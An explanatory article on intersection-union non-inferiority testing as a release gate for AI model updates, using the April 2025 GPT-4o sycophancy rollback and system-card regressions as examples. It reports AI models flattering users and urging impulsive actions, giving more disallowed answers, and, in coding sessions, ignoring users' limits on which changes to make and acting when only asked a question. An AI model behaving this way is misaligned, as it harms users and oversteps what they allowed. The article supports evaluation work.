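# Intersection-Union Testing When a Model Update Must Not Regress on Any Behavior

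## What does it mean to require that an update be no worse on any behavior?

An intersection-union test is a statistical procedure for showing that several claims are all true. It succeeds only if the evidence for each claim is strong enough by itself. Drug trials use it when a treatment has to work on more than one outcome. It also suits AI developers, who may replace the model behind a chatbot every month or two. A new version can be better on average and still flatter users more, or invent more facts, than the old one. A developer may therefore want evidence that none of dozens of such behaviors has become worse by more than a small amount.

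### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behavior. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day.

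The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test material before launch, generally looked good, including those that tested behavior. In an A/B test, the small group of users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later described as the wrong call. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. The update also combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

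OpenAI already had evaluations for hallucination and deception, but it used them mostly to track overall progress, and they did not directly block a launch. After the rollback, it committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements are imperfect and the A/B results look good. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it had alignment evaluations that a model must pass before the company's staff can use it widely.

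A promise to block failing updates still leaves open what counts as a failure and who decides. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August 2026 ChatGPT update, includes a test with simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of replies that broke policy rose from 3.3% for the previous model to 9.9% for the new one, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company called this a statistically significant regression but released the model because it had seen no such increase in tests with real users, and said it would investigate the mismatch. That may have been reasonable, but a developer who wants to rule out such judgments has to write down, before seeing any results, how much worse is too much and how strong the evidence must be.

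### Measuring a change in one behavior

A *behavior metric* is the rate at which a model shows one unwanted behavior on a fixed set of test prompts. The model answers every prompt, and a grader, usually another language model with written instructions, labels whether each answer shows the behavior. If 200 answers out of 2,000 show it, the rate is 10%. Published tables often give the share of acceptable answers instead, for which higher is better.

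The *incumbent* is the model in service, and the *candidate* is the update that might replace it. Both have to answer the same prompts at the same settings, because a setting can matter more than the update. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open model on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a copy trained on sound advice. With reasoning off, it turned down chances to expand its own resources or access 30 percentage points less often than that copy did.

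The *difference*, d, is the candidate's true rate minus the incumbent's, so a positive d is a regression. The true rate is the rate a model would show over all prompts of the kind that the test set samples, and a finite test can only estimate it. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, describes an evaluation as an experiment with a noisy result. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of ChatGPT's default model on 13 categories of disallowed content. Twelve categories improved, but on extremism the rate of bad answers went from 6.7% to 7.5%. From that estimated difference of +0.8 points alone, we can't tell whether the model really regressed or the increase was due to chance.

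Results vary by chance with the choice of prompts, and also because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Kaplan asked each of 40 model configurations the same questions twice. On 180 prompts about self-interest, the two results typically differed by about 3 points, even though nothing had changed between the runs.

Using the same prompts for both models removes some of this noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the differences question by question for that reason. A prompt that trips up one model tends to trip up the other, and the shared part cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the standard formula. Here A and B are the two models' results on a prompt, and the covariance measures how far they rise and fall together:

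Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

All the calculations that follow use the same example, in which a developer measures 30 behaviors with 2,000 prompts each. On every behavior, the incumbent and the candidate get different labels on 10% of the prompts, and the developer will tolerate a regression of up to 2 percentage points. The example takes the margins and the accuracy of the graders as given.

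Score each prompt +1 if only the candidate shows the behavior, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 if the two agree. The average score is the estimated difference. If the candidate is truly no different, +1 and −1 each turn up on 5% of prompts, so the mean is 0 and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.10. The *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is the square root of the variance divided by the number of prompts:

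√(0.10 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0071, or about 0.71 percentage points

Testing the models on separate prompt sets would estimate the difference less precisely. If each model showed the behavior on 10% of its own 2,000 prompts, the two per-prompt variances of 0.09 would add up to 0.18, and the standard error of the difference would be 0.95 percentage points. Matching the paired design's precision would take 3,600 prompts per model.

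The example's 10% disagreement rate is plausible for a behavior that appears on about one prompt in nine. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the model's average score, and this equals 0.10 when p is about 11%. The evidence comes from benchmarks with right and wrong answers, though, and Wang leaves open how well it carries over to other evaluations. Two versions of one model may disagree less often than this. Wang also found that randomness in the answers usually contributes more error than the choice of questions, so a developer who can collect several answers per prompt could reduce the error further by averaging them.

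### The non-inferiority test

The tolerated 2 points are the *margin*, the largest regression on a behavior that the developer will accept, fixed before the test. Passing a behavior whenever the estimated regression is smaller than the margin ignores noise, and a candidate that is truly 2 points worse would pass about half the time. *Alteron* (2026), a testing tool for text classifiers, uses roughly this rule. It runs every version on one stored test set and flags a regression when the observed change crosses a preset threshold. Over three updates, it flagged 16 regressions and treated 11 of them as reasons to block release.

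A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the candidate. It starts from the assumption, which statisticians call the null hypothesis, that the candidate is worse by the full margin or more. The behavior passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. In practice, that means:

estimated difference + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The 1.645 comes from the bell curve. An estimate lands more than 1.645 standard errors below the truth only 5% of the time, so a behavior that has regressed by exactly the margin has a 5% chance of passing. That 5% is the *level*, or alpha. For a particular result, the *one-sided p-value* is the chance of an estimate at least this favorable if the true regression were exactly at the margin, and the behavior passes if the p-value is below 0.05. The test is "one-sided" because it guards only against errors that make the update look better than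 it is. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) covers the same design in medicine, with pairs of patients or measurements in place of pairs of answers.

In the example, 1.645 × 0.71 is 1.16, so the estimated difference has to be below 2 − 1.16 = 0.84 points. The two models disagree on 200 of the 2,000 prompts. If the candidate alone misbehaves on 108 of those and the incumbent alone on 92, the estimate is 0.8 points and the p-value is about 0.045, so the behavior passes. If the split is 109 to 91, the estimate is 0.9 points and the p-value is 0.06, so it fails.

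Failing the test does not prove that an update causes harm. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Test?*, a guide for product teams, gives an example about page loading with a margin of 50 milliseconds. If the data show a slowdown somewhere between 5 and 35 milliseconds, the change passes. If the range is 5 to 65, the result is inconclusive because the true slowdown could be on either side of the margin. The result is also inconclusive for a candidate that fails at 109 to 91.

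So how often does a harmless update pass? If a behavior has not changed at all, the estimate scatters around zero with a standard error of 0.71, and the cutoff of 0.84 lies 1.18 standard errors above zero. The bell curve puts 88% of its area below that point. The same arithmetic works for other true changes:

| True change in the unwanted behavior | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1 point better | 99.5% |
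| 0.5 points better | 97% |
| No change | 88% |
| 0.5 points worse | 68% |
| 1 point worse | 41% |
| 2 points worse (at the margin) | 5% |
| 3 points worse | 0.1% |

The test's *power* is the probability that it passes a candidate that is truly within the margin. Power is low in the middle of the table. A candidate with a 1-point regression is acceptable by the developer's own standard but fails the test more than half the time.

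With 4,000 prompts per behavior, an unchanged behavior passes 99% of the time. With 1,000, the standard error grows to one point and the behavior passes only 64% of the time. Real test sets can be rather small for a 2-point margin. The automated evaluations of mental health and self-harm conversations that OpenAI described in October 2025 had more than 1,000 conversations each. With Kaplan's 30 questions on self-interest, each in six wordings, the smallest shift that could be reliably detected was about 3 points in the steadiest configuration and 6.5 to 11 points in the others.

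Answers to rewordings of one question tend to be correlated, so Kaplan counts the six wordings of each question as one piece of evidence, for a total of 30 instead of 180. The 2,000 prompts in the example have to be independent in the same sense. Sampling the same item repeatedly also produces correlated answers, and according to *evalci*, a standard error that accounts for this can be more than three times the naive one. If the developer's standard error of 0.71 were too small by a factor of three, a behavior 2 points worse would pass about 29% of the time instead of 5%.

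### The all-must-pass rule

Under the *all-must-pass rule*, a developer releases the candidate only if it passes a separate non-inferiority test on every behavior, and otherwise keeps the incumbent. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) sets out the rule for model updates, using languages, tasks or groups of customers instead of behaviors. In the example, if the candidate fails the test on one of the 30 behaviors, the incumbent stays in service, however much the candidate improved on the other 29. A developer can apply the rule by checking whether the largest of the 30 p-values is below 0.05.

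The intersection-union test gets its name partly from its null hypothesis, which is a union of possibilities that the candidate is worse by more than the margin on at least one of the 30 behaviors. We can reject this null only if we reject it for every behavior. Releasing a candidate that is truly worse by more than the margin on at least one behavior is a *false release*, and the rule keeps the probability of a false release at or below 5%.

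That protection covers only the behaviors the developer measures. Zhang and colleagues exclude undiscovered weak spots and later shifts in how people use the model from their guarantee. An all-must-pass rule could not have blocked the GPT-4o update for sycophancy, because the launch process had no metric for it. The obvious remedy is to measure more behaviors. Each new one can be tested at the full 5% level without weakening the protection, but each is also one more test that a harmless update can fail by bad luck.

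## Is it enough that no regression was statistically significant?

A developer could avoid most of these chance rejections of harmless updates by releasing the candidate unless some behavior is significantly worse. This *no-detected-harm rule* is easy to confuse with the all-must-pass rule because both test every behavior, but it limits only how often the developer blocks a harmless update. It does not limit how often the developer releases a harmful one, which can be almost every time if the evaluation is small.

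### Three release rules

For each behavior, the developer has an estimated difference, its standard error (SE) and a margin. There are three common ways to turn these into a decision:

| Rule | The behavior passes if | Error the rule limits to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | estimate < margin | None |
| No detected harm | estimate − 1.645 × SE < 0 | Failing a behavior that has not changed |
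| Non-inferiority | estimate + 1.645 × SE < margin | Passing a behavior that is worse by the margin or more |

The point-estimate rule passes a behavior that is worse by exactly the margin about half the time, and adding prompts doesn't change that.

The three rules use the same confidence interval, which runs from 1.645 standard errors below the estimate to 1.645 above it. The point-estimate rule uses the middle, the no-detected-harm rule uses the favorable end, and the non-inferiority rule uses the unfavorable end. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), a paper on comparing prediction models, also describes the non-inferiority test in terms of the unfavorable end.

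Zhang and colleagues compare the same rules, but their no-detected-harm rule blocks an update only if the regression is significantly larger than the margin, so it is even easier to pass. In their example, the candidate is truly 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. This candidate passes the no-detected-harm rule about 56% of the time and the non-inferiority rule less than 0.1% of the time.

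### "Not statistically significant" in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model in April, compares it with GPT-5.4 Thinking on nine categories of disallowed content. The prompts come from real conversations that OpenAI chose because earlier models had handled them badly, so the scores do not predict error rates in ordinary use. The table gives the share of acceptable answers, with the change in unacceptable answers worked out in the last column:

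| Category | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | Change in bad answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 97.1% | 97.9% | −0.8 |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 100.0% | 99.3% | +0.7 |
| Harassment | 79.0% | 82.2% | −3.2 |
| Extremism | 100.0% | 92.5% | +7.5 |
| Hate | 94.3% | 86.8% | +7.5 |
| Self-harm | 98.7% | 95.9% | +2.8 |
| Violence | 83.1% | 84.6% | −1.5 |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 92.5% | +0.8 |
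| Sexual content involving minors | 96.6% | 94.1% | +2.5 |

GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor in six of the nine categories. OpenAI concluded that the two perform on par, and wrote that "for most categories, regressions are not statistically significant." It used similar wording for GPT-5.5's results on prompts with images.

Chance could easily produce a regression that is not statistically significant even if the two models were equally safe, but the true regression may not be small. For example, if the sexual content category had 200 prompts and the models disagreed on 10% of them, the standard error of the 0.8-point change would be 2.2 points, and the interval would run from 2.9 points better to 4.5 points worse. A developer with a margin of 2 points couldn't rule out a regression more than twice that size.

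OpenAI did not list which categories the sentence covers, and its table gives no prompt counts or intervals. But if each prompt counts once, extremism either was an exception to "most categories" or had few prompts. GPT-5.4 gave no bad answers there, so every disagreement went against GPT-5.5. If the models were equally safe, five disagreements would all go against GPT-5.5 only 1 time in 32, or about 3% of the time. With 70 or more prompts, a 7.5-point drop means at least five disagreements, which is enough for significance in a one-sided test. Failing 3 prompts out of 40 would also give exactly 92.5%, but that drop would not be significant.

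OpenAI investigated the low hate score and reports in a footnote that it came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which do not violate its policies. That may well be right, in which case the grader was at fault and not the model. But the table keeps the original score, so we can't see how large the regression is without those requests. It's also risky to look for grading mistakes only where the candidate did badly, since mistakes in its favor then stay in the results. A developer could avoid this by correcting the grading instructions and regrading both models on every prompt.

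OpenAI used the same wording again in its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra. It reported that, on prompts combining text and images, Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant." Neither card gives a margin for the claim. The Astra card does give 95% confidence intervals for one set of tests, which uses a fixed list of adversarial prompts. Readers can use such intervals to check a margin of their own, but only roughly, because separate intervals for two models don't reflect the precision gained by testing both on the same prompts.

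### How much harm a small test can miss

Suppose the developer in the running example has 200 prompts per behavior instead of 2,000. The models still disagree on 10% of prompts, so the standard error is √(0.10 / 200), or 2.24 points. On one behavior the candidate is truly 2.5 points worse, which exceeds the 2-point margin.

Suppose an update makes a behavior 2.5 points worse, and the estimate of that regression has a standard error of 2.24 points. A one-sided 5% test of "no change" detects the regression only if the estimate is above 1.645 × 2.24 = 3.7 points. The estimate falls below 3.7 about 70% of the time, and the behavior then passes.

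That result is for a single test. A developer who runs 30 tests will usually want to correct for multiple testing, and the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by 30. Each test then finds a significant regression only if the estimate is at least 2.94 standard errors, or 6.6 points, above zero, so it misses the 2.5-point regression 96.5% of the time. The non-inferiority test passes the behavior only if the estimate is below 2 − 3.7 = −1.7 points, so the candidate has to look clearly better than the incumbent. With a true regression of 2.5 points, that happens about 3% of the time.

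The same calculation for larger test sets gives the chance that this harmful behavior passes:

| Prompts | Point estimate | No detected harm | No detected harm, corrected for 30 tests | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 70% | 96.5% | 3% |
| 500 | 36% | 45% | 88% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 20% | 67% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 24% | 3% | 27% | 1% |

With 2,000 prompts, the uncorrected no-detected-harm rule does fairly well, but it gets much easier to pass as the test set shrinks. Fewer prompts mean a larger standard error, which the rule subtracts from the estimated regression, so a developer with less evidence can pass with a larger estimated regression. With 40 prompts, the models would disagree on about four. Even if all four went against the candidate, the p-value would be 1/16, or about 6%, which is too high to block the update. After a correction for 30 tests, blocking the update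 would take at least ten disagreements, all against the candidate.

This is a bad incentive, since a team under pressure to ship could get more updates through by testing less. The non-inferiority rule adds the standard error to the estimate, so a smaller test makes passing harder. With 200 prompts, a behavior that has not changed passes only about 23% of the time, so 200 prompts are too few for a 2-point margin. A developer using the non-inferiority rule will find that out when harmless updates keep failing, but one using the no-detected-harm rule may never notice.

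### A simulation of harmful releases

Zhang and colleagues simulated the rules on updates with 1, 8 or 32 slices, their equivalent of behaviors. Each slice had 512 prompts and a margin of 2 points. In the harmful scenario, one slice was truly 2.2 points worse and all the others were 8 points better, so every release was a mistake. They ran 20,000 trials for each number of slices and gave every rule the same simulated data. These are the shares of trials that ended in a harmful release:

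| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm, corrected for the number of slices | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority on every slice (exact intersection-union test) | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| The same, with a Bonferroni correction | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Non-inferiority with a more cautious bound | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

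The "exact" test uses the binomial distribution instead of the bell curve. The more cautious bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, holds for any scores within a known range but gives a wider interval.

The no-detected-harm rule gets worse as slices are added because of the correction for multiple comparisons. Each extra slice lowers the significance threshold for all of them, so a developer who tests more slices becomes less likely to act on a regression in any of them. The non-inferiority rule does not need this correction. Its harmful-release rate stayed below 5% at every number of slices, although it became less likely to release safe updates as slices were added.

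The harmful slice in this simulation is only 0.2 points beyond the margin, which is about as hard to detect as a violation can be. That is a fair test of a guarantee that must hold for every harmful update, but a typical bad update would not have a 99.7% release rate. Under a normal approximation, with 32 slices and 512 prompts each, a regression would have to be about 6 points, three times the margin, for the no-detected-harm rule to catch it 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also ran 32-slice trials in which half or all of the simulated prompts shared their random variation across slices. The release rates barely changed, at 99.7% to 99.8% for the no-detected-harm rule and 2.8% to 2.9% for the intersection-union test.

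### What tests for harm are good for

Tests for harm are still useful, mainly because they can catch large problems with relatively few prompts. Suppose that, out of 200 prompts, only the candidate misbehaves on 15% and only the incumbent misbehaves on 5%, a regression of 10 points. An uncorrected test detects it about 95% of the time, and a test corrected for 30 behaviors about 62% of the time. Developers can also use significant results to decide which behaviors to investigate. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.5, it found significant increases in a few behaviors, such as ignoring users' limits on which changes to make and acting when the user had only asked a question.

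*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind for monitoring models that change after an audit. It treats the evidence as winnings in a betting game. The bettor starts with 1 unit and uses a small neural network, which learns from earlier prompts, to bet on differences between the two models' scores. If the models differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The test raises an alarm at 20 units, so the auditor can check after every batch of prompts without increasing the false alarm rate.

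Researchers removed the safety training from three open models, producing ten corrupted versions of each, and tested for toxic answers. For one of the models, Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, with at most 2,000 samples. When they compared a model with itself, the test raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time. The test works well as an alarm, but its 5% guarantee covers only false alarms. It missed a real change in about a fifth of the runs on those mildly corrupted versions.

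When there are many behaviors, using such alarms to decide on releases forces a trade-off between false alarms and missed regressions, and only more data can reduce both. Without a correction, each unchanged behavior has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, an update that changes none of 30 behaviors sets off at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The Bonferroni correction lowers this to about 5%, but at 200 prompts it raises the chance of missing the 2.5-point regression from 70% to 96.5%.

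Spotify runs both kinds of test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the company's rule for deciding whether to ship a change to its app. At least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, must improve significantly, and every guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, must pass a non-inferiority test. No metric may get significantly worse. Spotify checks this with deterioration tests on all success and guardrail metrics, and on some metrics that get no other test, such as the share of users whose app crashes. The experiment must also pass validity checks, such as whether users were split between the groups as planned.

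The extra test matters because a behavior can pass the non-inferiority test and still be significantly worse. With 8,000 prompts per behavior, the standard error in the running example falls to 0.35 points. An estimated regression of 1 point then passes, since its upper confidence bound of 1 + 0.58 is below the 2-point margin, but it is also significantly above zero. The candidate is almost certainly worse, though by a tolerable amount. A developer may still want to know that before releasing it, and Spotify's rule would block it.

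Adding deterioration tests can't increase the risk of a false release, because they only give a change more ways to fail. They do make good changes fail more often, so Schultzberg and colleagues correct these tests for the total number of deterioration and validity tests and plan for larger samples. A no-detected-harm test is reasonable as an addition to proof of non-inferiority, but not as a replacement for it.

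*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), a paper on auditing updates with live traffic, also separates the two claims. The auditor can issue a certificate that the regression is smaller than the tolerance, or an alarm that a regression exists. Both statements are correct when the true regression is between zero and the tolerance. If the data support neither, the auditor collects more labels, and the absence of an alarm does not count as a pass.

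### Two release gates from 2026

Some recent systems measure uncertainty but still let a candidate through on weak evidence. AGO, a tool from the Italian consulting firm Protom, decides whether a new version of a system that answers questions from a company's documents is ready for use. It estimates the probability that the true pass rate has dropped by more than 3 points. In its stricter setting, it promotes the version if that probability is below 40%, sends it to a human reviewer if it is between 40% and 80%, and blocks it if it is 80% or more. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, compare AGO with a naive gate that promotes any version whose observed pass rate is no more than 3 points below the old version's.

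In simulations with 20 to 200 test cases, the naive gate promoted 29% to 42% of versions that were truly 5 points worse, and AGO promoted 22% to 35%. With its default setting, which requires a review only at 50% or above, AGO promoted 30% to 44%, no better than the naive gate.

The thresholds explain most of this. AGO starts with no assumption about which version is better, so its probability of a regression beyond the margin is close to the p-value of a non-inferiority test. Promoting everything below 40% is roughly a non-inferiority test at a level of 40% instead of 5%, and a 50% threshold is roughly the point-estimate rule. With a threshold of 5% and 200 cases, the gate would promote about 1% of the worse versions, but also only about 22% of versions that had not changed, compared with 76% in the stricter setting. Zeloni and colleagues chose their thresholds for consulting projects with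 small test sets, where people review every version that the gate does not promote, but review is not required for the 22% to 35% of worse versions that it promotes.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026) describes a system that trains a language model on problems the model itself proposes. A gate decides whether each new version replaces the current one. The new version must beat the current model in a significance test at the 5% level, but the check for regressions only requires its observed scores to stay within fixed limits. Accuracy may drop by at most 5 points on the test sets of earlier releases and by at most 2 points on a fixed "anchor" set of general tasks. The gate also reports a confidence interval for the anchor score, but the interval does not affect the decision.

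Schröder noticed that the 2-point limit was stricter than it looked. On an anchor set of 40 questions, one net lost answer is a drop of 2.5 points, so the limit allows no net losses. But the check is still inaccurate. If the two models disagree on 10% of the questions, an unchanged candidate passes about 60% of the time, and one that is truly 2.5 points worse passes about 40% of the time. Schröder has since added a 200-question set, on which the limit allows four net losses. An unchanged candidate would then pass about 84% of the time, but the worse one would still pass close to half the time.

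## Why can every behavior be tested at the full 5% level?

The all-must-pass rule needs no correction for running 30 tests at the 5% level, because a candidate that passes one test by luck still has to pass the other 29. The usual advice to correct for many tests applies to studies in which one lucky result is enough to claim a discovery.

### The proof

Write d₁ to d₃₀ for the candidate's true differences on the 30 behaviors and m for the margin. The null hypothesis, which the data have to overturn before a release, is that at least one difference reaches the margin:

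d₁ ≥ m or d₂ ≥ m or … or d₃₀ ≥ m

Each part describes a set of possible candidates, and "or" joins the sets into a union. The developer wants to show the opposite:

d₁ < m and d₂ < m and … and d₃₀ < m

Here "and" keeps only the candidates that belong to all 30 sets, which is their intersection.

Now suppose the candidate really is too much worse on at least one behavior, say sycophancy. The developer releases it only if it passes all 30 tests, so it has to pass the sycophancy test. That test passes a model at or beyond the margin at most 5% of the time. The chance of passing all 30 tests can't be larger than the chance of passing one of them, so the chance of a false release is also at most 5%:

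P(all 30 pass) ≤ P(sycophancy passes) ≤ 0.05

This is the whole proof. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) covers the general version in a few lines. The proof doesn't use the other 29 tests, so it holds however their results are related. For example, flattery and agreement with false claims may well rise and fall together. This correlation changes how often a harmful candidate passes, but it can't push the rate above 5%.

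Because the proof deals with one behavior at a time, the tests can use different levels. A developer who worries most about help with weapons could test that behavior at 1% and the rest at 5%, and would then have at most a 1% chance of releasing a candidate that regressed beyond the margin on weapons. By the same reasoning, if an underestimated standard error lets a model at the margin pass the sycophancy test 29% of the time, the limit on false releases rises to 29%, even if the other tests are sound.

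The proof also means that the largest of the 30 p-values is, without adjustment, a valid p-value for the release as a whole. If it is 0.03, the candidate passes at the 5% level but fails at the 1% level.

### When one success is enough

The union-intersection test reverses the arrangement. Its null hypothesis is an intersection, such as "the update improved neither sycophancy nor factual accuracy," and its claim is a union, "the update improved at least one of them." Suppose a developer tests each behavior for improvement at the 5% level and makes this claim if either test is significant. If the update changed neither behavior and the two results are independent, the developer will make a false claim with probability 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Testing each behavior at 2.5% lowers this to 4.9%.

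For a release decision on the same two behaviors, the developer needs evidence that both are within the margin. If the tests are independent, a candidate exactly at the margin on both behaviors passes both tests 0.05² = 0.25% of the time. A candidate at the margin on sycophancy but far better on accuracy passes both 5% of the time, and no candidate at or beyond a margin can pass both more often than that.

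The chance that several things all happen is never larger than the smallest of their individual chances, which is already at most 5% without a correction. The Bonferroni correction is meant for the chance that at least one of them happens, which can be as large as the sum of their chances, so it keeps that sum at 5%.

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives an example in which each outcome has a 2.5% chance of a false success. If success on either of two independent outcomes is enough, the chance of a false conclusion is about 5%. If success on any one of ten is enough, the chance is about 22%.

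Spotify's rule for app changes combines both kinds of test, since a change needs to succeed on only one success metric but must pass every guardrail. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that the error rate of an "at-least-one" rule stays within its limit if each of M tests runs at alpha divided by M, and they do not adjust the level of the "all-or-none" guardrail tests. With four success metrics and ten guardrails, for example, each success metric is tested at 1.25% and each guardrail at the full 5%. Schultzberg and colleagues also point out that the standard corrections assume a company will ship if any metric improves, and that companies seldom decide this way.

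The names "intersection-union" and "union-intersection" are easy to swap. In a blog discussion about drug trials, several commenters credited Roger Berger, the statistician behind the 1980 proof, with a "union-intersection method." Berger corrected them in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014). His method was the intersection-union one, and the union-intersection method needs stricter individual tests.

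### The cost of an unneeded correction

If a developer applied the Bonferroni correction anyway, to be safe, each test in the running example would run at 5% / 30, or 0.17%. The estimated difference would have to be 2.94 standard errors below the margin instead of 1.645. The candidate would then have to score at least 0.08 points better than the incumbent on all 30 behaviors, instead of at most 0.84 points worse.

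An unchanged behavior would pass this stricter test 46% of the time instead of 88%. To get back to 88%, the developer would need about 4,240 prompts per behavior, or 67,000 more in total. The limit on false releases would fall from 5% to 0.17%. A developer who wants that much protection can explicitly set alpha to 0.17%, but a 5% limit doesn't require the stricter test.

### Fabric, generic drugs and guardrails

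Erich Lehmann's *Testing Multiparameter Hypotheses* (1952) contains an early result about the rule. The paper mostly deals with the reverse problem, in which the null hypothesis is an intersection, but one of its theorems covers a union. Leon Gleser named the intersection-union test in a 1973 abstract. Berger's 1980 report, which *Technometrics* published in 1982, applied the test to acceptance sampling, where a buyer inspects a sample of a product to decide whether the product is good enough. Berger was surprised not to find such a simple test in the literature on hypothesis testing or quality control, though two other statisticians had proved a special case for comparing regression lines.

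His example is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine industry standards. Among other things, it had to withstand 50 pounds of pull and 15,000 cycles of abrasion, keep its color in water and light, and pass a flammability test. Some of these properties are measurements, others are counts of samples that pass, and some are probably correlated. A realistic statistical model of all nine together would be very hard to build, but the intersection-union test requires only a test of each, which is easy. Similarly, a developer checking a model update can combine tests of a sycophancy rate and an average accuracy score without modeling how the two are related.

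In 1996, Berger and Jason Hsu wrote about intersection-union tests for bioequivalence, which requires a new version of a drug, such as a generic, to deliver about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original. The amount must be neither too low nor too high, so there are two claims to prove. The standard procedure tests each at the 5% level, with no correction.

A developer can use the same method for a behavior that can go wrong in either direction, such as how often a model refuses requests. If the refusal rate may move by up to 2 points either way, the estimated change in the running example must be between −0.84 and +0.84 points to pass both tests. If the true refusal rate hasn't changed, this happens about 76% of the time.

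Drug trials also use the rule for separate outcomes. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both the pain and another bothersome symptom. The FDA calls such outcomes co-primary endpoints, and the trial succeeds only if each one succeeds at the ordinary level. In 2007, Offen, Chuang-Stein and other drug-industry statisticians listed disorders for which regulators required co-primary endpoints.

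### How often a harmful update gets through

The 5% is a ceiling, and most harmful candidates get through far less often. Suppose the candidate is a hair beyond the margin on one behavior, and the 30 estimates are independent. The chance of a false release then depends on the other 29 behaviors:

| True change in the other 29 behaviors | Chance of a false release |
|---|---|
| 2 points worse (at the margin) | 0.05³⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹ |
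| No change | 0.13% |
| 0.5 points better | 2.1% |
| 1 point better | 4.4% |
| 2 points better | 5.0% |

The rate gets close to 5% only when the other tests almost never fail. Berger proved that the 5% ceiling can't be lowered, because a product that barely fails one standard and easily meets all the others gets through at a rate arbitrarily close to 5%. A single near miss is the hardest fault to catch, because a buyer has more chances to notice a problem when a product violates many standards. Zhang and colleagues simulated almost that case, so their harmful-release rate hardly changed between 8 and 32 slices.

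Correlation can also bring the rate close to 5%. If all 30 estimates were perfectly correlated, a candidate just beyond the margin on every behavior would pass all the tests or fail them all, and it would pass about 5% of the time.

### Are there sharper tests?

The rule seems to waste some of its error allowance. With two independent behaviors, a candidate barely inside both margins is acceptable but passes only slightly more than 0.25% of the time. Several statisticians have tried to build tests that pass more acceptable candidates while keeping the error rate at or below 5%.

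Berger (1988), in *Uniformly More Powerful Tests for Hypotheses Concerning Linear Inequalities and Normal Means*, scores each behavior by the number of standard errors by which its estimate beats the margin. The all-must-pass rule requires every score to be at least 1.645. Berger divides the scale above zero into ten bands, with cutoffs at 1.645, 1.28, 1.04, 0.84 and so on down to zero. If a behavior is exactly at the margin, its score has a 5% chance of landing in any particular band. With two behaviors, Test I releases the candidate if both scores land in the same band.

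Suppose sycophancy is exactly at the margin. Whichever band the other behavior's score lands in, the sycophancy score has only a 5% chance of landing there too, so the false-release rate is at most 5%. Berger's Test II also adds nine of the ten bands below zero, where both estimates are worse than the margin. He checked by computer that its false-release rate still stays within 5%. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, later constructed a test that is more powerful than the ordinary one and doesn't need Berger's restrictions on how the estimates are correlated.

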